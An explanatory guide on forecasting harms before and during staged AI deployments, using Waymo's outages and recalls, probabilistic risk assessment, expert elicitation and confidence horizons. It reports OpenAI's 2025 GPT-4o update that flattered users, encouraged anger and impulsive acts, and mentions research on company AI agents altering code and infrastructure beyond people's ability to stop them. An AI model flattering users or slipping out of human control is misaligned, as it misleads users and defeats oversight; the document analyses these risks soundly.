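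A company can also repair every copy at once. After the power cut, Waymo added alerts for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark a region as having a blackout. A Waymo director told the city's supervisors that its cars can then cross dark junctions without contacting a remote worker (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the queue example, removing three-quarters of the extra requests would reduce the workers needed from 90 to 60, fewer than the 70 on duty.

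But that repair addresses only one shared cause. In July 2026, holiday traffic jams drained the batteries of idling Waymo cars, which then blocked San Francisco's streets for hours (Trock, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, 2026). In November, several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Less than a week later, Waymo announced a pause across the Bay Area before more storms arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). A company can pause a whole fleet, whereas thousands of human drivers would each decide for themselves whether to stay off the road.

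Central control is risky too, because a faulty update can also reach every copy. Sharing a pool of workers has a similar drawback. In the queue example, about one request in 200 would have to wait on an ordinary day with 70 workers and 3,000 cars, compared with one in three with seven workers and 300 cars. The larger pool is more efficient when requests are independent, so lean staffing looks safe until a shared cause produces a surge in requests.

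### How well the forecasting methods work

Developers have four main ways to look for these harms before launch.

**Stress tests** put the system under extreme conditions, such as a lost network connection or a city without working traffic lights. They can show that a failure is possible and which copies it would affect, but not how often the conditions will occur.

**Load tests** send the system as much work as it would receive at launch or during a surge. The results are easy to check because the developer can measure waiting times directly. Many load tests cover only computers, so they would miss a bottleneck like Waymo's, which was people. The test also has to include how cars or users behave while they wait, since a stalled car can delay others.

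**Agent-based simulations** give each car, customer or company its own rules and let them interact. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) used one to find the fewest remote drivers that would keep trucks' waiting times below a chosen limit. In one scenario, 125 remote drivers replaced 250 truck drivers. Such results depend on how the simulated requests arrive. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) provides queueing theory for remote assistance in which tasks arrive in large groups, which is closer to what happens in a surge.

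**Structured scenario analysis** starts with a list of everything the copies share, including suppliers, staff, maps and the weather. For each item, the team works out what would happen if it failed for all the copies, or if they all needed it at once. Goodall's calculation is a good example. It described the mechanism behind the San Francisco failure in advance but gave no probability of such an event.

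None of the four seems to have a record of checked forecasts comparable to deployment simulation's. Large correlated failures are rare and companies seldom publish the details, so there are few outcomes to compare with forecasts. One power cut can confirm that a mechanism is real, but it can't show whether an estimate of once in five years was right. A developer should therefore treat the results as estimates of how bad an event could be, and separately estimate how often it will happen, stating openly that the second estimate is uncertain.

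Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests to the advice assistant leads to a ten-minute phone call with a nurse. The pilot produces one call a day, and the launch would produce 1,000, enough to keep an average of seven nurses busy around the clock. If a medicine recall multiplied the calls by 20 for a day, the service would need 140 nurses. The developer may have little idea how often such surges will happen, but it can find out before launch what the assistant tells a caller when no nurse is free.

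## Combine the parts into an estimate of harm

A misleading answer does no harm if the user ignores it or a pharmacist spots the mistake. To forecast harm, the advice assistant's developer has to estimate both how many failures there will be and what happens after each one. One method is probabilistic risk assessment, in which an assessor traces the paths from a failure to harm, assigns a probability to each step, and works out how uncertain the result is.

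The method comes from the aerospace and nuclear industries. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) credits a 1975 US study of nuclear reactor safety with the method's first large-scale use. That study divided a catastrophic failure into smaller events whose probabilities engineers could estimate.

### Follow each path from failure to harm

An event tree starts with a failure and works forwards. This table follows one branch for the 7,300 misleading answers a day that the assistant would give at launch. The probabilities are invented.

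| Step | Probability, given the steps before | Cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives a misleading answer | | 7,300 |
| The user acts on it | 20% | 1,460 |
| Nobody else catches the mistake in time | 50% | 730 |
| The mistake causes serious injury or loss | 1% | 7.3 |

Overall, 1 misleading answer in 1,000 leads to harm, which gives about 7 harms a day.

Each probability applies only to the cases that reach that step. People who act on a chatbot's answer may be the ones with nobody else to ask, so the 50% figure needs to describe them rather than users in general. The developer can also use the tree to see how much each safeguard contributes. If people stop consulting pharmacists because the assistant is more convenient, and the 50% rises to 75%, there will be 11 harms a day even though the assistant is no worse.

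A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards to its possible causes. Suppose the assistant gets a dose wrong if it misreads the unit of weight (2% of dosing questions) or relies on an outdated web page (1%). If these are independent, the chance of a wrong dose is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99), or about 3%. A wrong dose reaches the user only if a filter also misses it. If the filter misses 10% of wrong doses, whatever their cause, the chance that one reaches the user is about 0.3%. But if the filter misreads units in the same way as the assistant, it will pass every unit mistake, and that chance will be about 2%.

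### Carry the uncertainty through

The estimate of 7 harms a day is the product of three uncertain numbers. Suppose the developer is 90% confident that each is within a certain factor of its best estimate:

- **Exposure** is 10 million requests a day, within a factor of 2.
- **The failure rate** is 7.3 per 10,000 requests, within a factor of 5. This is wider than the pilot's counts alone would suggest, because the public's novices may differ from the pilot's.
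- **The chance of harm** is 1 in 1,000 failures, within a factor of 3.

If all three were at their upper limits, the total would be 2 × 5 × 3 = 30 times the best estimate, or 219 harms a day. This is unlikely if the errors are independent, because some will probably be too high and others too low. To combine them, the developer can work with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. If each error is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, the squares of the logarithms add up:

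combined factor = e^√((ln 2)² + (ln 5)² + (ln 3)²) ≈ 7.9

The 90% range is therefore about 1 to 58 harms a day. Under these assumptions, the chance of more than 219 is about 0.3%.

Errors are correlated when one mistaken assumption affects several numbers. If more of the public are seriously ill than the developer expects, the assistant may fail more often and each failure may do more damage. Errors can also offset each other. A judge that flags trivial mistakes will raise the measured failure rate, but a smaller share of those failures will lead to harm.

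| Relationship between the errors | Combined factor | Harms a day |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 8 | 1 to 58 |
| Failure rate and chance of harm have a correlation of 0.5 | 12 | 0.6 to 85 |
| Failure rate and chance of harm have a correlation of −0.5 | 5 | 1.5 to 36 |
| All three move together | 30 | 0.2 to 219 |

Jackson and colleagues note that most current AI risk models assume their factors are independent, usually without good reason. The assumption gets harder to check as a risk model adds factors, since 5 factors form 10 pairs and 10 factors form 45.

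A Bayesian network can represent some of these links as a diagram in which each factor's probability depends on the factors that influence it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using such networks to set the point at which a risk becomes intolerable. However, a yes-or-no factor with ten yes-or-no causes needs up to 1,024 probabilities. A standard network also can't contain feedback loops, such as attackers and defenders responding to each other.

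The best estimate of 7 harms a day is a median, so the true figure is as likely to be above it as below. The average is higher, at about 16 in the independent case, because the range extends much further above the median than below it. A company that sets aside money for compensation should use the average.

Correlated failures need their own entry in the forecast because a daily average doesn't show how many people one failure can harm at once. For example, an outage that harmed 10,000 people once in five years would add only 5.5 harms a day to the average.

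### Adapt the method to general-purpose AI

Nobody can yet divide a language model into parts with known failure rates, as an engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers. The model may also fail in ways its developer did not foresee. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) makes three main changes to deal with these problems.

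To avoid assessing only the best-known dangers, assessors work through a list of the system's aspects, including its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and its affordances, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do. They then trace paths from these aspects to possible harms, and from harms back to possible causes. For the advice assistant, they might start from its ability to pay bills and ask what harm could follow, then start from a user losing their savings and ask what could have caused it. Finally, they place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.

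Giving bands is more honest than giving a precise figure that nobody can justify, but multiplying them soon produces a very wide range. If the top of each band is 10 times the bottom, the top of the range for the product of three factors is about 54 times the bottom when the errors are independent and log-normal, and 1,000 times when they move together. The assessors still have to choose the bands, often without any record of similar failures.

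### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cyberattacks have a longer record, and researchers have modelled them in more detail. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine models, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Most of the team's core members work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk. Each model has the same basic structure:

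expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

They divided the chance of success into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, and multiplied the probabilities of the steps. They estimated the risk without AI from past incidents, industry reports and experts' corrections. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had AI that could solve security problems of a given difficulty. For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model to simulate five different experts.

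The team combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each factor from its range and multiplies the values together. In each round, all the values came from a single expert, so if that expert was pessimistic about every factor, the result reflected that. This preserves one source of correlation that mixing values from different experts would remove.

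With the AI available in late 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest rise in phishing. It fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but part of the fall seems to be an error. They often gave narrower ranges than the original data did, which removed some of the most damaging outcomes and lowered the average.

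In the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If all three quantities in the formula were 70% too low, the estimated damage would be too low by a factor of 37. This helps explain why the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'.

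Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They assumed that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards, and their models leave out improvements in defence. The figures for current AI are also out of date, because newer systems solve nearly all the problems in one of the two benchmarks the team used.

### Ask experts where data are missing

The assistant's developer may have no data on how often people act on a misleading answer, so it may have to ask doctors, lawyers and benefits advisers. An unstructured meeting would give too much weight to whoever spoke first or most confidently. Murray and colleagues used a procedure called IDEA, which is designed to reduce such biases:

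1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the evidence alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits.
2. **Discuss.** The experts compare their estimates and reasons, with a facilitator.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert gives a second set of figures privately.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second set.

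When experts' estimates differ widely, the choice of method for combining them matters. If one expert puts a probability at 1% and another at 0.01%, the ordinary average is about 0.5%, while the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is 0.1%. A simulation that draws from each expert's estimate in turn preserves the disagreement in its results.

Organisers can also give more weight to experts who perform well on questions with known answers. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces this practice to work by Cooke in 1991. For example, organisers might ask each expert for 90% ranges on 20 medical statistics. A well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about 18 of the true values. An expert whose ranges contain only 8 is overconfident and should get little weight. Ranges that are accurate but extremely wide add little information.

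Murray and colleagues gave their nine experts equal weight, but they checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as people might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, so some were about as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed with it, although this doesn't show who was right.

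Expertise in a subject does not guarantee good forecasts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* compared forecasts with the result of a randomised trial that tested whether language models help people do laboratory work. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events in many fields, were more accurate than experts in biosecurity and virology. This was only one trial, but it suggests that a forecasting panel should include both groups.

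After the participants saw the trial's result and each other's forecasts, their estimates of the risk of a human-caused outbreak moved much closer together. The new estimates could still all be wrong, because the trial measured laboratory skill, not outbreaks.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found more disagreement about risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and concentration of power. On severity, the experts differed most about extreme outcomes. More data would not settle some of the disagreements because they were about values, such as who should be responsible for harm caused by several AI systems together.

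Experts who are unsure of a risk's size can still estimate how much it would change. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. The fivefold increase might be useful to a regulator even if both figures were too high or too low by the same factor.

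### The dispute over false precision

Murray and colleagues argue that specific numbers help experts find exactly where they disagree. If one expert calls the advice assistant's risk "moderate" and another calls it "high", they may not know why they differ. With an event tree, they might discover that one expects 20% of users to act on a misleading answer and the other expects 60%, and a survey could help settle that disagreement. A company can also use the numbers to compare the assistant's risks with each other and with the cost of reducing them.

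Critics reply that a number can seem more reliable than the evidence behind it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a report led by researchers at Oxford, warns of "a false sense of precision", especially when people compare different kinds of risk or use scores to allocate resources. The report does not reject quantification, but it says there is no settled way to present estimates that are useful for decisions without hiding uncertainty.

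Giving a range only partly answers this objection, because it covers errors in the paths the assessor included but not the paths nobody thought of. If the developer's tree leaves out parents who give a child's weight in pounds, the true number of harms could be above 58 a day even if every probability in the tree is right. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds, because they cover only some scenarios. Adding detail to those scenarios can make an estimate look more accurate without accounting for the missing ones.

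The objection is strongest when nobody knows how the harm would happen. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) considers the danger that a company's own AI agents could change its code and infrastructure in ways that people could not stop or reverse in time. It rejects step-by-step probabilities for this risk because there is no accepted list of the steps, no catastrophic case to learn from, and no mature test of how likely models are to behave this way.

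They instead examined who is supposed to control the agents, what those people can see, and how quickly they can act. For example, they questioned whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay is adequate given how fast agents work. A company can shorten that delay without knowing the probability of a disaster.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues estimate the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks in dollars but give no overall figure for biological weapons, because they consider the evidence too thin. The advice assistant is closer to the cyberattack case, since its developer can measure or survey most of the steps.

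Different kinds of harm are also hard to add together. Ziosi and colleagues point out that financial losses, physical injuries and violations of rights may have no common unit, and that it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable. The assistant's developer can avoid some of this difficulty by reporting injuries, financial losses and privacy leaks separately.

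### Decisions that a wide range can support

A range of 1 to 58 harms a day may still be enough for a decision. If the developer has set a launch limit of 100 expected harms a day, the whole range is below the limit, and the chance of exceeding it is about 2% in the independent case. If the limit is 10, the chance is about 40%, so the developer needs better evidence or stronger safeguards.

Anterola and colleagues used this approach to estimate the extra damage from cyberattacks if the public had access to an AI model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. Their central estimate was $67.9 billion a year, based on $500 billion of existing damage from cybercrime. The existing damage could be from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the estimate could range from about $14 billion to $136 billion.

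That entire range is far above the $1 billion that Anterola and colleagues used as a reference point. The figure comes from a California law on catastrophic risk, which applies it to a single incident rather than a year's total. The estimate for access by vetted customers was below $1 billion at the central level of existing damage but close to it near the top of the range, so the conclusion that vetted access stays below $1 billion is much less secure. The researchers chose many of the other inputs themselves. Even at the lowest level of existing damage, however, those inputs would have to make the estimate for public access about 14 times too high for the correct figure to be below $1 billion.

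Jackson and colleagues note that two models may produce different estimates of total damage and still rank the same safeguard as the one that would prevent the most. Suppose the assistant's developer can afford either a feature that halves novices' failure rate or one that eliminates trained users' failures. The feature for novices would prevent 3,500 misleading answers a day, and the other would prevent 300. The feature for novices is therefore the better choice whether the total is 1 harm a day or 58, unless trained users' misleading answers are more than about 12 times as likely to cause harm as novices' are.

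The developer can find which unknown adds most to the uncertainty by fixing one number at a time and recalculating the range. Knowing the exposure exactly would narrow the range only slightly, from 1–58 to 1–51, but knowing the failure rate exactly would narrow it to 2–27. This is another reason to put more novices in the pilot before refining the forecast of demand.

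## Expand in stages and test the forecast at each one

Slightly more than one person dies for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. After years of carrying the public, Waymo had driven only 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

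Strong evidence from before the test can reduce the test distance required. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites an analysis in which a developer is already 90% confident that its cars are 100 times safer than the target. The developer then needs 69 million test miles, which is still far too many to drive before the cars enter service.

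Bishop and colleagues ask how much further operation an accident-free record justifies. They call this the confidence horizon, the amount of future operation that a developer can be confident will be accident-free, at a chosen confidence level such as 95%. The developer expands within the horizon, and if no accident occurs, the longer record extends it.

### How much further operation a clean record justifies

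Suppose a car has completed n trips without an accident, and the developer wants to run kn more. Before the first trip, the developer had confidence P that the car had no fault that could cause an accident. If it has one, each trip has an unknown probability q of an accident.

Let x be (1 − q)^n, the chance that a faulty car would have completed the past trips safely. Its chance of completing both the past and the future trips safely is x^(k+1). The developer does not know x, so it uses conservative Bayesian inference and takes the value that gives the lowest confidence:

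guaranteed confidence = the minimum, over x from 0 to 1, of [P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P)x]

With P = 0.92 and k = 5, different values of x give these results:

| Chance that a faulty car would have had no accident so far (x) | Confidence in no accident during the future trips |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 96.0% |
| 69% | 95.2% |
| 90% | 97.0% |
| 99% | 99.6% |

A very dangerous fault would probably have caused an accident already, and a very mild one is unlikely to cause one soon. The worst case is a fault between these extremes, but even then the developer can be about 95% confident of avoiding an accident. A year without an accident therefore justifies five more years of operation with the same number of cars.

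The result depends heavily on P. Bishop and colleagues calculate the P that a developer needs for different horizons:

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | P needed for 90% confidence | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A developer that starts with 50% confidence and then builds a clean record can justify further operation equal to only a fifth of what it has already completed. To justify 100 times what it has completed, it must have been about 95% confident before the first trip, so the clean record adds almost nothing.

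### Why growth shortens the horizon

The formula measures the horizon in trips or car-months, so a growing fleet reaches it sooner. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a test fleet that grows from one car to three and then nine. The developer starts with 80% confidence that the accident rate is at most one per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence that there will be no accident.

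In a short test, a rate that low is almost equivalent to having no fault. If each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, the chance of an accident in 100 car-months at that rate would be only 1%. The developer can therefore use P = 0.8, which gives k = 3.

| Month | Cars | Car-months completed before | Further car-months justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | None from the record |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
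| 3 | 9 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 onwards | 9 | 13 | 39 (about 4.3 months) |

In month 1 there is no record, so the guaranteed confidence is only about 80%, less than the developer wanted. The developer would need another precaution that month, such as a safety driver. The 90% for each later month also assumes that the earlier months went well. Over the whole test, the chance of an accident could be as high as about 20%.

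Now suppose a factory adds cars at a constant rate. Total operation grows with the square of time, because both the number of cars and the time each has been running increase. If t is the time since production began and h is the horizon in calendar time, then

(t + h)² = (k + 1)t², so h = (√(k + 1) − 1) × t

For k = 5, h is about 1.45 times t, so a year without an accident justifies about 17 more months, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size.

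Raising production shortens the horizon further. After five years at a constant production rate, the horizon is 7.2 years. It drops to 5.8 years if the company then doubles production, and to 4.5 years if the company quadruples it.

The horizon can drop much more when a pilot ends. If five vehicles run for two years without an accident, the horizon for those five is ten years. If the company then adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon falls to about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that would keep the horizon above 15 months.

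By the same calculation with k = 5, 300,000 requests without a dangerous answer in the advice assistant's pilot would justify only 1.5 million more. That is 150 days of requests at the pilot's volume but less than four hours at the launch volume.

### Objections to relying on a clean record

Koopman (2022) argues in *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* that using accident-free testing to justify more testing exposes road users to undue risk, even when the argument begins with a belief that the system is probably perfect. Koopman applies the same criticism to phased releases of software updates.

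The test fleet example supports this concern. If the car has a dangerous fault, an accident may be the first sign of it, and other road users never agreed to take part in the test. Staging limits how many people a faulty car can hurt before the company stops the test, but it doesn't make the first car safe.

P is also hard to justify. Bishop and colleagues think a high value is plausible for a simple vehicle in a controlled place, such as an autonomous crane in a factory, but not for a car that uses machine learning on public roads. They also point out that expensive, carefully checked systems have had serious faults. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. If a developer assumes P = 0.92 when the evidence supports only 0.8, the guaranteed confidence for k = 5 is 88% instead of 95%, so the chance of an accident could be more than twice what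 the developer thinks.

Koopman suggests instead basing expansion on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a safety case might include the claim that the car recognises closed lanes. If a car drives into one, that claim is false and the company has a reason to stop, even if nobody was hurt. A developer can use the safety case to decide whether to expand and the confidence horizon to limit how far.

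The formula also assumes that the chance of an accident per trip stays the same, so the old record may be weaker evidence after a software change or in new conditions. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer record to predict winter driving, and a single test car can't sample every region where the fleet will operate.

Failure records that omit the type of failure can make a system look safer than it is. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned move or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real danger, but some logs record only that it failed. The type of failure can be hard to determine later, because a safe outcome after the car brakes does not show that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad find that conclusions from such logs can be dangerously optimistic, even when an assessor tries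 to use them cautiously.

Finally, the method works only until the first accident, which removes all the confidence the record had built up. That may be reasonable for a car that should go 100 million kilometres without a serious accident, but not for the advice assistant, whose developer expects about one dangerous answer per million requests. That developer should instead predict the number of failures at each stage and compare the prediction with the actual count.

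### How Waymo approves an expansion

Waymo combines forecasts, tests and limits on exposure. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, who work at the company, describe the twelve criteria it uses to review a new release:

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How difficult an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
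| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets its written requirements, and the risk from any it fails |
| Collision avoidance testing | How well the car responds when other road users create a conflict, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Forecast crashes per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff have to retrieve |
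| Rules of the road | How often the car breaks traffic rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones come to light |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by the worst harm they could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve known risks on time |
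| Field safety | Problems in cars already in service, and whether to suspend the service |

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes how the company applies this review to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new types of vehicle. Specialists report on each criterion to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to a safety board. The board decides whether to approve the release and on what terms. It can exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog, cap the fleet's total mileage, divide the mileage between cities and introduce the release gradually.

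Waymo sets its targets before each review, which makes it harder to lower them after a disappointing result. But Favarò and colleagues don't publish the targets, and the board uses judgement to combine the criteria, so an outsider can't tell how close a release came to failing.

### What Waymo's crash record missed

By its own analysis, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes over its 271.3 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers.

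The human figure comes from police reports in the same counties, adjusted for where Waymo's cars drive. Waymo also raised it to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that increase, the reduction would still be about 74%.

For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction was 95%, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 85% to 99%.

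The reduction in injury crashes has been stable as the fleet has grown. It was also 82% in the company's analyses of 170 million miles and 220 million miles. Because these totals overlap, a change in recent performance would have only a small effect on the overall figure. But for it to stay at 82%, the reduction over the newest 51 million miles must have been roughly 80% to 85%, assuming a similar human crash rate. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports an independent study of about 50 million miles that also found a large reduction, though it defined a crash differently.

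This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do. But the human benchmark excludes freeways, where Waymo began expanding its service in 2025.

In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones near Phoenix six times, five of them on one day, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars responded to closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to a filing quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, attributes the incidents to software that sometimes put too much weight on avoiding other hazards and sometimes failed to recognise the construction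 zone.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and began installing new software on June 16. But 11 more closed-lane incidents followed between October 1 and November 9 (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other cities too. It later recalled all 4,488 of its cars, though it did not yet have a final remedy.

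Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents, so they added nothing to its crash rate. They were still dangerous, because a car in a closed lane could hit a construction worker. A stopping rule based only on crashes would have let the service continue.

Waymo's own monitoring led it to restrict freeway driving twice before anybody was hurt, but both times the problem came back after the company eased the restrictions. It needed better evidence that each fix had worked. To show that its cars enter fewer than 1 in 100 closures, they would have to handle about 300 in a row without a mistake. Cars usually meet few closures in ordinary driving, so much of this evidence would have to come from simulations or test tracks.

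Counting incidents is also a poor way to judge the fix. There were 13 in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn, but the comparison means little unless we know how many closures the cars encountered in each period. The seven cars that entered closed lanes on May 18 may have done so because of one shared failure rather than seven separate ones.

The average crash rate hid other problems too. Waymo's cars have illegally passed stopped school buses, and most of the incidents under review occurred after the company said it had finished installing a fix in November 2025, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The fix may still have lowered the rate of violations, since the fleet was growing, but it did not eliminate them. On faster roads, the cars could slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, according to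 NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Stopped cars caused the harm during the San Francisco power cut.

Some of Waymo's twelve criteria, including those on traffic rules and impeded progress, cover these risks. The company had therefore thought of the right categories, but either its forecasts were too low or it accepted risks that turned out to be too high. A forecast for freeway driving should include a predicted rate of closed-lane entries, and if the actual rate is higher, a good crash record on city streets should not make up for it.

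### A staged test that measured the wrong thing

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model could validate users' doubts, encourage their anger or urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to reverse it three days later.

OpenAI had first tested the update on a small share of users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that these users seemed to like the new version and that the company's other tests also looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results, and none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

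The user test measured, among other things, how often people gave an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI had also used these ratings to train the update, and it later concluded that they can favour agreeable answers. Sycophancy could therefore improve a model's results in the test. A larger test with the same measure would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The advice assistant could have the same problem. A user who wants to stop taking a medicine may give a thumbs-up to an answer that says it is safe to stop. The developer could ask doctors to judge a random sample of answers without telling them which version produced each answer or how users rated it. It should also give expert testers a way to delay the release when they notice a problem the existing measures do not cover.

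### A plan for each stage

Before each stage, the developer should write down how much exposure it will allow, what it expects to happen, what would make it stop, how long it will wait for slow harms and how it will reverse the change. Suppose the advice assistant's developer predicts 5 to 40 dangerous answers per 10 million requests. Its plan might look like this:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
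|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure cap | 100,000 requests a day | 1 million a day | 10 million a day |
| Counting period | 30 days | 30 days | Each day |
| Predicted dangerous answers | 1.5 to 12 | 15 to 120 | 5 to 40 |
| Stop if there are more than | 20 | 150 | 60 |
| Wait for slow harms | 30 more days at the same cap | 30 more days at the same cap | Continue follow-up |
| Way to reverse | Return users to the pilot version | Return users to the Stage 1 version | Return users to the Stage 2 version |

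The developer should choose users at random from the people it plans to serve, because volunteers may be unusually skilled or enthusiastic. It should also make sure important groups, such as novices, send enough requests to give a useful count. Before raising the exposure cap, it should run a load test at the next stage's volume.

Each stage should improve the forecast for the next. If Stage 2 produces 45 dangerous answers in 30 million requests, the best estimate for the full launch is 15 a day, with a 95% range of about 11 to 20. This range is much narrower than the original 5 to 40, but it applies only if the next users resemble the current ones. A count far below the prediction, such as two, also needs an explanation, because the judge may be missing most of the dangerous answers.

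**Stopping rule.** The limit on dangerous answers should be high enough that chance rarely triggers it, but low enough to catch a serious error in the forecast. In Stage 1, the count would exceed 20 only about 1% of the time if the true rate were at the top of the predicted range, but about 96% of the time if the rate were 10 per million requests, which would mean 100 dangerous answers a day at launch. Some events should stop the expansion after a single case, such as the assistant sending one user's medical records to another. The rule should also specify what evidence the developer needs before restarting, since installing a fix is not enough.

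**Waiting time.** Suppose the assistant invents a legal deadline once in 10,000 requests, and users discover the mistake 30 days later. At Stage 1 volumes, 300 people would receive an invented deadline before the first of them discovered the mistake. If the developer moved to Stage 2 after only 14 days, 1,740 would. The plan therefore keeps the cap in place for 30 days after the counting period, so that the last users counted have time to discover a mistake. Some harms, such as emotional dependence, may take much longer to appear, so the developer may have to follow the early users for months after expanding.

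**Ability to reverse.** OpenAI needed about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o. At the assistant's launch volume, a day's delay would mean about 7,300 more misleading answers. The developer should practise restoring the previous version during Stage 1 and measure how long it takes. It also needs to find out which effects this would not undo. Restoring the old model would not correct a child's weight that the new one had stored wrongly in memory, or reopen a clinic's telephone line that had closed because patients were using the assistant. The developer could delete information stored during a faulty release, and ask clinics to keep their telephone lines open until the last stage has run for several months.

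## Make the forecast checkable by others

Suppose the advice assistant's developer tells a regulator that it expects "a small number of dangerous answers" after the public launch. Nobody could later show that this forecast was wrong, because almost any result would fit it. To make the forecast checkable, the developer has to settle seven things before anyone knows the outcome:

| Element | The developer's forecast |
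|---|---|
| Event | Answers that would probably cause serious injury, or a loss of more than $1,000, if a typical user followed them |
| Dates | March 1 to March 30, 2027 |
| Plan | The Stage 2 model, with no new tools, answers 10 million requests a day from the public |
| Range | An average of 20 a day, with a 90% range of 10 to 40 |
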